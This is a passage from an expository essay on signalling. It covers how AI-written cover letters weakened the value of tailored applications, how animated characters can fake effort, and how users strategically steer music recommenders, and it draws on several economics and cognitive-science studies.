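Interview rates fit this pattern. In paediatrics, which allows five signals, the median programme interviewed 86% of the MD applicants who signalled it and 59% of those who did not. In orthopaedic surgery, which allows 30, the figures were 26% and 0%. (The signal limits are for 2027 and the interview rates are from 2026.) Orthopaedic surgery is also much harder to get into, so the number of signals does not explain the whole difference. But most applicants in that specialty now almost need to signal a programme to be considered.

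A large signal budget may be useful even though it reveals little about enthusiasm. If an application without a signal is hopeless, people have less reason to send it, and APCCMPD describes a large budget as a "soft cap" on applications. The internal medicine association, AAIM, moved to 15 signals in 2024 partly to curb the growth in applications. A specialty that mainly wants fewer applications can therefore set a larger budget than one that wants to identify the keenest applicants.

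Applicants to two related specialties can also have more signals than a director realizes. In the 2026 season, applicants had 15 signals for intensive care and another 15 for the combined specialty of lung and intensive-care medicine. About three quarters of the intensive-care applicants applied to both and so had 30. A director could not easily tell whether a signal was one of 15 or one of 30. APCCMPD considered a single shared budget but decided against it for now because it might be unfair to people who really wanted both. It also worried that a badly managed system could lead everyone to apply to both specialties just to get more signals. It recommended cutting the intensive-care budget to ten instead.

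The committee also recommended abolishing the gold and silver tiers, saying that many programmes treated the two alike. The AAMC's figures suggest that the tiers were not interchangeable. The median programme in the combined specialty interviewed 80% of MD applicants who sent it a gold signal and 51% of those who sent a silver one. Some of that gap may reflect where applicants chose to send their gold signals. For 2027, applicants to the combined specialty have 15 signals of a single kind, so they can no longer use them to show which three programmes they want most.

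## Job applications after AI made them cheap to write

Unlike a limited signal, a tailored application letter got its credibility from the work of writing it. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an applicant had to read a job advertisement closely to tailor a letter to it. Afterwards she could paste the advertisement into a chatbot and have it write the letter. Jobs and employers did not change nearly as fast, so economists could study what happens to a signal when it suddenly takes less work to produce.

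### What a tailored letter used to show

Wharton economist Judd Kessler writes in Knowledge at Wharton that a good cover letter used to show both the candidate's quality and her interest in the job. Strong candidates found such a letter easier to write (differential cost, as in Spence's model), and keen candidates had more reason to spend hours on it (differential benefit).

A tailored cover letter reflected both an applicant's writing ability and their interest in the job. Suppose that a good writer takes one hour to write one and a poor writer takes three, that an hour is worth 10 to each of them, and that the letter raises the chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points. The good writer will send one if the job is worth at least 100 to her, and the poor writer if it is worth at least 300 to him. An employer who receives a tailored letter can't tell a good writer with moderate interest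 from a poor writer who badly wants the job. This may not matter much while letters are informative, since the employer might be glad of either applicant, but it matters once they stop being informative, because a substitute that shows ability may show nothing about interest.

### How a fall in cost ends separation

Now suppose that all applicants want the job equally and that half of them are able. A tailored letter costs an able applicant 4 and a less able one 12. Employers favour tailored letters, so sending one is worth 8 on average to either type. Able applicants gain 4 by sending one, while less able applicants would lose 4 and so send a generic letter instead. An employer who picks someone with a tailored letter therefore always gets an able worker.

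Then software cuts everyone's cost by the same proportion. After a cut of a quarter, the letter costs 3 and 9, and the same applicants send one as before. After a cut of half, it costs 2 and 6, and everyone sends one. Half the tailored letters now come from less able applicants, so an employer who picks someone who sent one does no better than picking at random. The letter stops working as a signal once the cost has fallen by a third, which brings a less able applicant's cost down to 8.

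Employers who notice will stop favouring tailored letters, but applicants may have to keep sending them if a generic letter now suggests they didn't bother. Employers could also ask for more elaborate letters. With costs halved, a letter twice as elaborate would again cost 4 and 12. But a letter can match an advertisement only so closely, and few employers want to read one ten times as long. If the software reduces everyone's cost to the same few pence, even a longer letter will not identify able applicants. It could still identify keen ones, who will accept more of any burden to get the job.

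### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off digital jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the post and understood how complex the job was. The other four were about general merits such as relevant experience and correct English. The tailoring scores counted double, unless the proposal was almost identical to another by the same freelancer, in which case they counted for nothing. The total ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's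 scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. That is far less effort than a degree or a fast requires, yet employers valued the tailoring it produced. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average winning bid was $113. Employers did not clearly value a proposal's general merits.

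In the last four months of the data, starting in late March 2024, the same advantage was worth $14.85. Galdin and Silbert conclude that employers "no longer demand signals", but that is too strong, because $14.85 is more than half the earlier figure. The proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers could learn less about the freelancers from the differences.

Before ChatGPT, the same freelancer scored higher on proposals she spent longer writing. In April 2023, the platform introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. In the 2024 data, proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, the ones that took longer scored lower.

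Tailoring also stopped predicting how well the job would go. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the tailoring scale was associated with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the chance that a hired freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating, among freelancers with similar reputations, prices and countries of residence. In 2024 the rise was about a quarter of a percentage point and could have been due to chance. The time a freelancer had spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could not see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. These figures cover only freelancers who were hired, and employers may have hired some with weak proposals for other merits.

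### The simulated market

Nobody has observed how the ability of the people hired on the platform changed. Galdin and Silbert estimate the change with a model in which more able freelancers find effort easier and so put more of it into their proposals. They use the price each freelancer asked and the time she spent on proposals before ChatGPT to work out what ability would have made those choices worthwhile. They then simulate the same market with proposals that take no effort and give employers no information, leaving everything else unchanged.

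In the simulation, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without informative proposals, freelancers compete harder on price, and the more able ones win fewer jobs because they tend to need higher pay. The average winning bid falls by 5%. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, so they end up about as well off as before. Freelancers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market.

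These results depend on the model's definition of ability, which includes anything that makes it easier for a freelancer to spend time on this application. Someone with a free afternoon or a liking for the project would count as more able, so part of the measured ability may be interest.

The simulation also removes all the information from proposals, but employers still paid $14.85 for some of it in 2024, so the real shift towards weaker freelancers was probably smaller than the simulated one. The platform's job completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99% of what it had been before, which is consistent with a smaller shift. But AI may also have helped weaker coders finish their jobs, which would hide a decline in the ability of the freelancers hired.

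### The platform's one-click letters

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) looks more closely at the platform's own tool, which wrote a cover letter tailored to the job post at one click. The platform released it without warning on 19 April 2023 to members whose plans cost $8.95 a month or more. Employers could not see who had used it. The study covers 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023, and measures tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shares with the post.

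Cui and colleagues compared freelancers with and without access to an AI cover-letter tool, before and after its launch. Access raised the tailoring of letters by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and by 1.31 among those who used the tool because they had access. Tailoring increased most among freelancers whose earlier letters had been generic, so the tool narrowed the gap in tailoring that had made letters informative.

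Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (the employer opening a private conversation) by 0.38 percentage points, from a base of 7.37%. Kessler treats this gain as established in an article for Knowledge at Wharton. Cui and colleagues call it only suggestive, because it disappears if the two groups' callback rates would have diverged even slightly without the tool. Such a divergence is hard to rule out because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better model than the first ChatGPT, five weeks before the tool launched.

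The fall in the value of tailoring is much clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Freelancers who wrote their own letters benefited less from tailoring them because employers could not be sure they had done the writing themselves. Employers who had recently hired on the platform discounted tailoring more than those who had not.

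Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, or in the prices freelancers asked or received. The hiring result is consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the hiring rate falls only from 40.9% to 40.2% of posted jobs, a change that would be hard to detect in a few months of data. Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the people hired, so their results are also compatible with a shift in hiring from the most able fifth of workers to the least able fifth.

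The two studies disagree about prices. One reason may be that Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the launch, while the simulation describes a market that has fully adjusted. Another may be that real employers gave more weight to other evidence. In Galdin and Silbert's own records, the average winning bid fell by nearly 5% after ChatGPT, from $113 to $108. But the number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, which alone could have pushed prices down.

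### Letters that recruiters read closely

Freelancers write a few lines for a job that may last a day, but two field experiments from Tilburg University tested full cover letters for permanent jobs. For *Labor Market Signals*, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write to one of four large firms, including Philips and PwC. Only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. The firms' own recruiters graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

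Letters written with ChatGPT got grades more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, with weaker applicants gaining the most, but the writers were no more likely to get an interview. Recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter, and ChatGPT improved neither. It removed 39% of the grammatical mistakes but used longer words, which made the text harder to read. Students repeatedly asked it for help explaining their motivation, with little success. It mainly improved the standard parts of the letter, such as the introduction and conclusion.

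So the part of the letter that showed interest lost less of its value as a signal than the rest did. That may change, because the students used GPT-3.5, the best free version in the spring of 2024, and later models may be much better at making an applicant sound motivated. The study could also have missed a modest effect on interviews because its sample was small.

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. When the recruiters knew which letters had been written with AI, they gave higher marks to the best letters written without it and were more likely to want to interview the writers. Without this information, they did no better than chance at identifying the AI letters. An honest writer therefore gains from the recruiters' preference only if she can prove she wrote the letter herself.

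### When AI makes a signal more informative

AI can make experts easier or harder to tell from novices, depending on how much it helps each. Suppose that without AI an expert's pitch scores 8 and a novice's scores 5. If AI adds 2 to both, the gap is still 3, and a reader who knows about the AI can subtract 2. If it adds 1 to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, the pitches score 9 and 8, and a little luck can reverse their order. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, they score 11 and 6, and the expert is easier to spot than without AI. In the earlier example, able and less able applicants sent the same kind of letter because a letter could only be tailored or not, so the able could not distinguish themselves by writing a better one.

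Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model this idea in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* A pitch's quality depends on effort, expertise, luck and a boost from AI that varies from person to person. Some of that variation is unrelated to expertise, so it makes pitches a less reliable sign of expertise, much as differences in gaming ability do in Frankel and Kartik's model. For readers to judge more accurately, AI therefore has to help experts clearly more than novices. Accuracy can also improve in the opposite case, where AI helps novices so much that their pitches overtake the experts', because a reader who knew this could pick the weaker pitch.

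In one set of experiments, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators tried to judge the writers' expertise. The researchers already knew how expert each writer was. When the writers had ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors were 4% to 9% larger. On average, AI helped less expert writers slightly more than experts. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately, perhaps because poor English had been hiding their expertise.

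These experiments measure how much evidence about expertise is lost. The evaluators did not have to judge who most wanted the job or the investment. A letter could become useless for judging interest even if it became a better guide to some applicants' ability.

### What employers used instead

Cui and colleagues found that after the AI tool arrived on Freelancer.com, employers gave 22% more weight in callbacks to a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews. A good record shows ability and is hard to fake with a chatbot, but it shows almost nothing about interest in a particular job, because the same record accompanies every application. Relying on records also favours established freelancers. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of the freelancers who applied for jobs had never been hired on the platform.

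When the writers had AI, the evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments also wanted more evidence of other kinds, such as background checks. Like ratings, such evidence mostly shows ability, and so do references. In Knowledge at Wharton, Kessler describes an experiment in which he and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. The letters raised their employment over the next year by 4.5%. AI could write such a letter without reducing its value, which comes from the supervisor's willingness to stand by it.

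In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. These show ability directly, and may also show some interest because the candidate must give up time for them.

Kessler recommends that employers judge how keen applicants are by the time they spend in person, for example over coffee with a current employee. An applicant can use software to send hundreds of letters but must still spend an hour on each meeting. However, an employer who counts meetings may pick the person with the most spare time, just as a queue for tickets can favor people who have time to wait.

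Limiting the number of applications could also make each one a sign of interest, as limiting signals does in medical hiring. Freelancer.com had such limits before the AI tool arrived. Free members could make six bids a month, and members who paid $8.95 could make 100. A bid from a free member is a better sign of interest, but employers can't see which plan an applicant has, so the limits told them little about who wanted the job most. Cui and colleagues suggest that the limits may still have prevented a surge in applications after the tool's launch.

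Employers might not need a costly signal of interest when work is easy to find. Galdin and Silbert point out that applicants in such a market could use AI to explain what kinds of jobs they want, and would have little reason to lie.

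## A simulated character that pretends its load is heavy

Someone who watches a man drag a box uphill sees the effort directly, unlike an employer reading a tailored letter, but still has to infer from the man's movements how heavy the box is and how much he wants it at the top. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an animated character whose movements exploit this reasoning.

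### Working back from an action to a goal

Planning starts with a goal and looks for the best actions to reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals and costs would have made them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, modelled it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is how likely the onlooker thought the goal was beforehand. P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way, which the onlooker estimates by imagining how such a person would plan. People don't always pick their best option, so the models usually make the probability of an action proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the action's value to the person after its costs. A higher *β* means the person picks the better option more reliably.

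Suppose a woman can pull a box to the top of a hill or leave it at the bottom, which is worth 0 to her. Having it at the top is worth either 2 to her (a mild want) or 6 (a strong one), and an onlooker thinks the two equally likely. Pulling a light box costs her 1 and pulling a heavy one costs 5. With *β* = 1, the rule gives these figures:

| Box | Chance she pulls it if she wants it mildly | Chance she pulls it if she wants it strongly | Onlooker's belief in a strong want once she pulls it |
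|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 73% | 99% | 58% |
| Heavy | 5% | 73% | 94% |

Pulling the light box is little evidence of how strong her desire is, because she would probably pull it either way. But someone with a mild desire would almost always leave the heavy box, so pulling it is strong evidence that her desire is strong.

The onlooker may also have to consider what the character believes. She might drag the box up the steep side only because she hasn't noticed the gentle path. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version of the rule that infers a person's beliefs and goals together.

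### Movements chosen for the viewer

An actor who knows how viewers reason can choose his movements to lead them to a particular conclusion. Chandra and colleagues call this inverse inverse planning. The actor picks the action that maximizes P(goal | action) for the goal he wants viewers to infer, even if a person who really had that goal would act more efficiently. For example, an actor playing a baby who wants a cupcake might set off in a direction that rules out nearby candy as the goal, even though another route would be more efficient.

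The researchers first tried this in a cartoon kitchen with a robot and a living cube of cheese. The cheese wants to reach a coloured tile but is weak, and the robot can push it. The robot's preference strength is a number between −3 and 3 that sets how much it gains or loses when the cheese succeeds. When a helpful robot simply followed its best plan, only 6% of viewers said it was helping. In one of these animations, the cheese reached its tile unaided, so the robot had no reason to step in.

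The researchers then had a program search for movements that would convince a simulated viewer that the robot was helping. In one of the resulting scenes, the robot pushes the cheese to its tile and then steps back. 73% of viewers said that the robot in these animations was helping. When the robot was meant to be hindering the cheese, the share who recognised this rose from 29% to 62%. The 98 participants could say only that the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or that they could not tell. The study therefore shows that the choice of movements can change which preference people infer, but it doesn't measure how strong they thought the preference was.

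The program also had to keep the scenes believable. A viewer who sees senseless movements may decide that the character has no goal, so the researchers rewarded movements that looked rational. They also kept the cheese's rate of successful moves close to the 60% that the kitchen's rules implied, because ten failures in a row would have looked contrived. Someone faking effort probably faces a similar limit, since too much groaning may make an onlooker doubt that the box is heavy.

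### The box on the hill

For the second test, the researchers attached a box to a springy character, much like a hopping desk lamp, on a simulated slope. They trained one controller to pull a light box uphill efficiently and another to pull a box five times as heavy. A simulated viewer then estimated the weight of a box by comparing each frame of an animation with what the two controllers would have done.

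The researchers made the mime by starting with the efficient movements for the light box and adjusting them little by little to make the simulated viewer more confident that the box was heavy. The hopper then seemed to struggle with a box it could have pulled easily.

Thirty-five people then watched pairs of animations online and picked the heavier box in each. When both hoppers were honest, they chose the heavy box over the light one 97% of the time. They judged the mime's box heavier than an equally light one 95.7% of the time, and heavier than the honest hopper's heavy box 68.6% of the time, although the heavy box weighed five times as much.

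If the mime had only looked as convincing as the honest hopper with the heavy box, viewers would have chosen each about half the time. They chose the mime more often because the researchers had selected its movements to make its load look heavy, whereas the honest hopper's training rewarded it for getting the box up the hill. An honest worker struggles only as much as the load requires, so onlookers who judge by appearance may choose a good faker instead.

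The viewers did not know that hoppers could mime, and nothing in the task gave them a reason to suspect it. The experiment therefore does not show how well people would do after a warning.

### From weight to wanting

The viewers were asked to judge weight, not how much the hopper wanted to reach the top. The claim that they would also have overestimated its desire is an inference that the experiment did not test. In the worked example, a viewer who mistakes the light box for a heavy one will be 94% sure that the desire is strong, when he should be 58% sure. He reasons correctly from effort to desire, but he overestimates the effort.

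A viewer might instead think the hopper is struggling because it is weak. He could still mistakenly conclude that it very much wants to reach the top, because even a light box is hard for a weak hopper to pull.

A human mime who pretends a box is heavy may really strain his muscles and sweat, so a heart-rate monitor would not reveal the pretense. But he makes the extra effort to influence what the audience believes, and the box would have reached the top without it. To judge how much he wants the box at the top, an onlooker has to know how much of the effort the job required.

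### Correcting for pretence

A strategic reader, who allows for the sender's wish to influence him, can include miming in Bayes' rule. Suppose that half of the boxes people pull are heavy, and that someone struggles visibly with probability 0.9 if the box is heavy and 0.05 if it is light. Without mimes, the chance that a struggling carrier has a heavy box is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 95%.

Now suppose that half of the people with light boxes mime, and that mimes struggle as often as people with heavy boxes do. The chance of seeing a struggle with a light box becomes ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.475, and the chance that a struggling carrier has a heavy box falls to

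0.9 / (0.9 + 0.475) ≈ 65%.

The figure would be 87% if only one in ten light-box carriers pretended to struggle, and 50% if they all did, in which case the reader would learn nothing from the struggle.

The same correction applies to preference strength. With the table's figures, and half of the pulled boxes heavy, a reader who knows only that someone pulled a box to the top should be about 76% sure that she strongly wanted it there. Seeing her struggle raises a naive reader's confidence to 92%, but a strategic reader's only to 81%, assuming that people mime equally often whether their want is mild or strong. Miming by half of the light-box carriers removes about two thirds of the confidence that the struggle would otherwise add.

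Watching more trips helps the strategic reader little. Suppose each person makes several trips with the same box, and the chances of a struggle are the same on every trip. After two trips with a struggle on each, a naive reader is 99.7% sure that the box is heavy, while the strategic reader is 67% sure, and more trips would barely raise that figure. Further struggles rule out honest people with light boxes, but there is one mime for every two people with heavy boxes, and the mimes struggle just as reliably. To get past two thirds, the strategic reader needs a test that mimes would fail, such as lifting the box himself or watching when the carrier thinks she is alone.

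To correct for miming, an observer needs to know how common heavy boxes are, how often honest carriers struggle with each kind of box, and how many people with light boxes mime. The last is the hardest to know because it depends on how the observer responds. Suppose a foreman sends a helper whenever he is at least 80% sure that a box is heavy. He should stop helping people who struggle when more than about 21% of light-box carriers are miming. But once he stops, nobody has a reason to mime, and a struggle becomes good evidence again. Last month's count of mimers could therefore mislead him this month.

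He also needs to know how mimes struggle. The mime on the hill looked more burdened than the hopper with the heavy box. Suppose that 10% of people with heavy boxes struggle dramatically, compared with 60% of mimes and none of the honest people with light boxes. If half of the light-box carriers mime, someone who struggles dramatically has a 25% chance of having a heavy box. A reader who knew this would trust the most dramatic struggles least, at least until the mimes learned to exaggerate less.

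### Seeing through a false lift

Faking a heavy load may be harder with a real body than with a simulated one. In 1983, Sverker Runeson and Gunilla Frykholm showed people films of an actor lifting a box, with only points of light visible at the joints. Viewers judged the box's weight very well even when the actor pretended it was heavier, according to *The Effect of Blurred Perceptual Training on the Decision Making*.

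Bingham explains which movements might reveal the weight. A lifter can choose to raise a box slowly to make it look heavy, so speed is a poor guide. But he also has to lean to keep his balance, and how far he leans depends on the load. If he leaned back as far with a light box as a heavy one requires, he would presumably fall over.

Later experiments with small objects suggest that people are much worse at this. Tidoni, Borgomaneri and colleagues (2013), in *Action Simulation Plays a Critical Role in Deceptive Action Recognition*, asked people to watch actors lift a cube and judge whether the actors were trying to deceive them about its weight. Cristiano, Finisguerra and colleagues, in *Functional role of the Theory of Mind Network*, used a version of this task with cubes of 100 and 500 grams. After two rounds of testing, they kept the 12 most suitable of 24 clips. Viewers had judged those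 12 correctly only 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Viewers may have done so much worse than in 1983 because the clips showed just a hand and a cube too light to need much balancing.

In the main experiment, Cristiano and colleagues told 19 participants that half of the clips were deceptive, and put a line such as "the actor is fake" before some of them. In the control condition, these descriptions had no consistent effect on the answers. When the researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate a region at the front of the brain, describing the actor as dishonest made people more suspicious of truthful lifts as well as deceptive ones, so the warning was not much use for telling them apart.

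### How onlookers treat a public display

A reader who can't tell a real struggle from a fake one can still ask whether the person knew someone was watching. There is good evidence that adults do something similar when they judge character. In the 14 studies reported in *Virtue Discounting* (Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2023), 9,360 participants read about people doing generous or fair things either in public or in private. On average, they rated the virtue of those who acted in public at 72 out of 100 and of those who acted in private at 82. The gap was 13 points for generosity and 7 for fairness.

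The discount depended on what participants thought the person's motives were, and it disappeared when they already knew them. Two of the studies included a version that didn't mention whether anyone was watching. In that version, participants rated generous people about as highly as those who had acted in private. If people judge effort in the same way, they may forget to discount it unless something draws their attention to the audience, and nothing did that for the viewers of the hopper.

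These participants judged the generosity and fairness of imaginary people, so nobody can say whether 10 points was the right amount to subtract. To test judgments of effort directly, researchers could show adults and children the same struggle twice, once by someone who knows he is being watched and once by someone who does not, and then ask how much the person wanted the goal in each case.

Many workers seem to expect their audience to give effort at least some weight. *Effort Provision in a Game of Luck* reports an experiment in which workers solved decoding tasks that earned their employer nothing. About 60% of the workers believed that whoever solved the most tasks would get the most money when the employer could see how many each had solved, but few believed this when the employer could not. A worker with this belief has a reason to look busy, whether or not the employer would actually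 pay for it.

### Exaggeration that helps the reader

People also exaggerate when they want to teach. A cook who is showing a beginner how to handle raw chicken may wash her hands far more conspicuously than she would alone. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a demonstrator who picks a path in proportion to how well it would reveal the rewards that she knows and the learner does not:

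P(path | rewards) ∝ P(rewards | path)^*α*.

The term on the right is the learner's inverse planning, and *α* is how strongly the demonstrator favours the clearest path. The mime uses the same method, except that the demonstrator wants the learner to believe something true.

In the first of two experiments, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others had to show a partner which one it was. On trials where one route distinguished the goal more clearly, the people showing a partner chose that route more often (1.8 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for the others).

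In the second experiment, tiles of three colours were each either safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous one lost the player points. People only doing the task walked straight to the goal. Those demonstrating it made detours across the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. The detours didn't reduce their winnings, because crossing safe tiles didn't lose them any points.

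Ho and colleagues then ran a standard learning algorithm on both sets of paths. The algorithm assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but it still inferred the true rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing. Efficient paths avoid many tiles simply because those tiles are out of the way, so they reveal little about which tiles are dangerous.

But the researchers had designed the algorithm to treat a coloured tile as either harmless or harmful, never attractive. Without that limit, a naive observer who saw someone walk back and forth across orange tiles might have concluded that she liked orange. The exaggeration helped the algorithm learn which tiles were safe, but it could have misled the algorithm about how much people wanted to stand on them.

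A reader who knows he is watching a demonstration can learn more than the algorithm did. If the demonstrator crosses orange and purple but never touches cyan, a naive reader can't tell whether cyan is dangerous or just wasn't on her way, but a reader who knows she is teaching can infer that it is dangerous, since she would have crossed it if it were safe. He is assuming that she wants him to learn the truth, which was fair here because the demonstrators' bonuses depended on how well their partners did. If someone paid her to keep him off a safe cyan tile, she would only have to walk around it, and he would be more confident in the wrong answer than a naive reader would be.

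## Listeners who change their behaviour to train a music recommender

Unlike the people who detoured across safe tiles to teach a partner, people who use a recommender system, software that picks songs or videos for each user, teach it for their own benefit, because what it learns from their clicks affects what it plays them later. This value learner serves each user separately, so one listener can get what he wants without anyone else losing.

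### Enjoyment now or better choices later

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, distinguish two kinds of user. A naive user does whatever he enjoys most at the moment. A strategic user considers how the platform will respond, and gives up some enjoyment now if better recommendations will more than make up for it. (Here the labels describe the sender, not the reader as in earlier sections.)

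Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to a user. He believes that if he watches it, the platform will show him only cat videos, worth 0.2 each, and that if he skips it, the platform will show him a mix of videos worth 0.5 each. With ten more videos to come, watching gives him 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 and skipping gives him 10 × 0.5 = 5, so a strategic user skips. With only three more, watching gives him 1.6 and skipping gives him 1.5, so he watches. If he thinks the platform counts only likes, he can watch the video without liking it and get 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 over ten more videos.

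A naive user would watch the video in every case, so researchers can detect strategic users without knowing what anybody truly likes. They can change what people believe about the algorithm, or how much their later recommendations depend on it, and see whether their behaviour changes.

### The music-player experiment

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. They recruited 750 people online to use it in two five-minute listening sessions each. The player picked songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour could not come from the software adapting to each person.

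At the start, half of the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, while the other half read that the researchers were studying what people in general like. In the first session, everyone was told to listen as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third got no such information. The researchers excluded people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually, which left 657 for the analysis.

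The group that read about likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, and the group that read about listening time used them 6.4 times. The first average is 1.8 times the second, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The group given no information averaged about nine. The instructions also affected how many people hardly used the buttons. Only 4% of the group that read about likes and dislikes rated one song or none, compared with 15% of the group given no information and 23% of the group that read about listening time.

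Average listening time per song hardly differed between the three groups. But a listener who wants to influence an algorithm that uses listening time should play some songs for longer and leave others sooner, which widens the spread of his listening times without necessarily changing the average. The spread was about a sixth wider in the group that read about listening time than in the group without information, and about a sixth narrower in the group that read about likes. Both differences could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested.

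The promise of recommendations had clearer effects. People who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent about a fifth less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these people were sifting through songs to give the algorithm more feedback, and gave up some enjoyment to do it. But people who skip faster also hear more songs, which may account for much of the increase in ratings. In a supplementary analysis, the promise did not clearly raise the share of songs people rated.

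None of these figures measures inflation. The researchers added likes and dislikes together, and they didn't know which songs each participant enjoyed. Someone who rates twelve songs instead of six may be telling the algorithm more without exaggerating. The experiment does show that a like depends partly on what the listener thinks the algorithm will do with it. A platform that ignores this may misread an increase in likes. In an example from Cen and colleagues, a new algorithm gets more likes because its suggestions are worse and users are trying to steer it elsewhere.

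### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

Participants may guess what a researcher hopes to see and do it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just read that the algorithm tracks likes may press the like button more often only because the instructions drew attention to it.

Cen and colleagues' best answer is that the promise of recommendations affected all five main measures, even though each participant saw only one description of the study and could not easily tell what the other half had read. They also point out that people who read about listening time used likes less, although their instructions never mentioned likes. This is weaker evidence, because a participant trying to oblige the researchers may concentrate on listening time and neglect likes.

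Their last argument is that the promise affected age groups differently. It added 5.6 quick skips among people under 35 and 1.3 among older people, whose ratings seemed to increase more. The researchers doubt that a wish to please would vary like this, but older and younger people could have different ideas of how to be helpful.

Another of their results fits self-interest better. The promise added 4.7 ratings among people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 among the rest. Frequent listeners have more to gain from good recommendations, so strategic ones should make more effort. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, and the estimates are imprecise.

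### False likes and hidden favourites

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to the algorithms on their own platforms or "hide" things from them. They had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes. But some people may adapt without noticing, since participants who said they had not changed their behaviour during the experiment responded to the instructions about as much as those who said they had.

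*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a similar survey of 100 American TikTok users, in which nearly 60% said they did things to shape their feeds.

Some participants described overstating their preferences. One participant in the music experiment hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. The like misrepresented the listener's opinion of the song but was a sincere request for more punk, and a recommender that treated it as a request would have served the listener well.

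Other people understate how much they like something. One participant, who may like only one type of song by an artist, sometimes doesn't give a thumbs-up to a song they enjoy, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Others use private browsing or keep separate accounts. In Haupt and colleagues' survey, nine people said that if TikTok had a private mode, they would watch more of the videos they now avoid for fear of clogging their feeds.

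In Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's model, a user can benefit from hiding a taste. Suppose a platform offers 50 horror films and 50 comedies, and a user would enjoy 40 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. The platform classifies each user as liking horror, comedy or everything. If this user clicks on whatever he enjoys, the platform classifies him as liking everything and splits his feed evenly between the two genres, so he enjoys half of what he sees. If he ignores the comedies, it shows him almost nothing but horror, and he enjoys about 80%. The platform, which aims for clicks, also benefits because he clicks more.

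In this model, the user has no reason to hide his tastes if all the films he enjoys belong to one of the platform's categories. If they don't, and he likes a larger share of one category than of the other, he benefits from hiding some of what he likes. This harms the platform later. Suppose the platform decides to show less horror because some of it is toxic. Judging by its records, this user never watches comedies, although he would enjoy one in five. Cen and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms that give users no reason to behave strategically. For example, a platform could let people choose between several algorithms or give them a better way of saying what they want.

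### Why exaggeration has a limit

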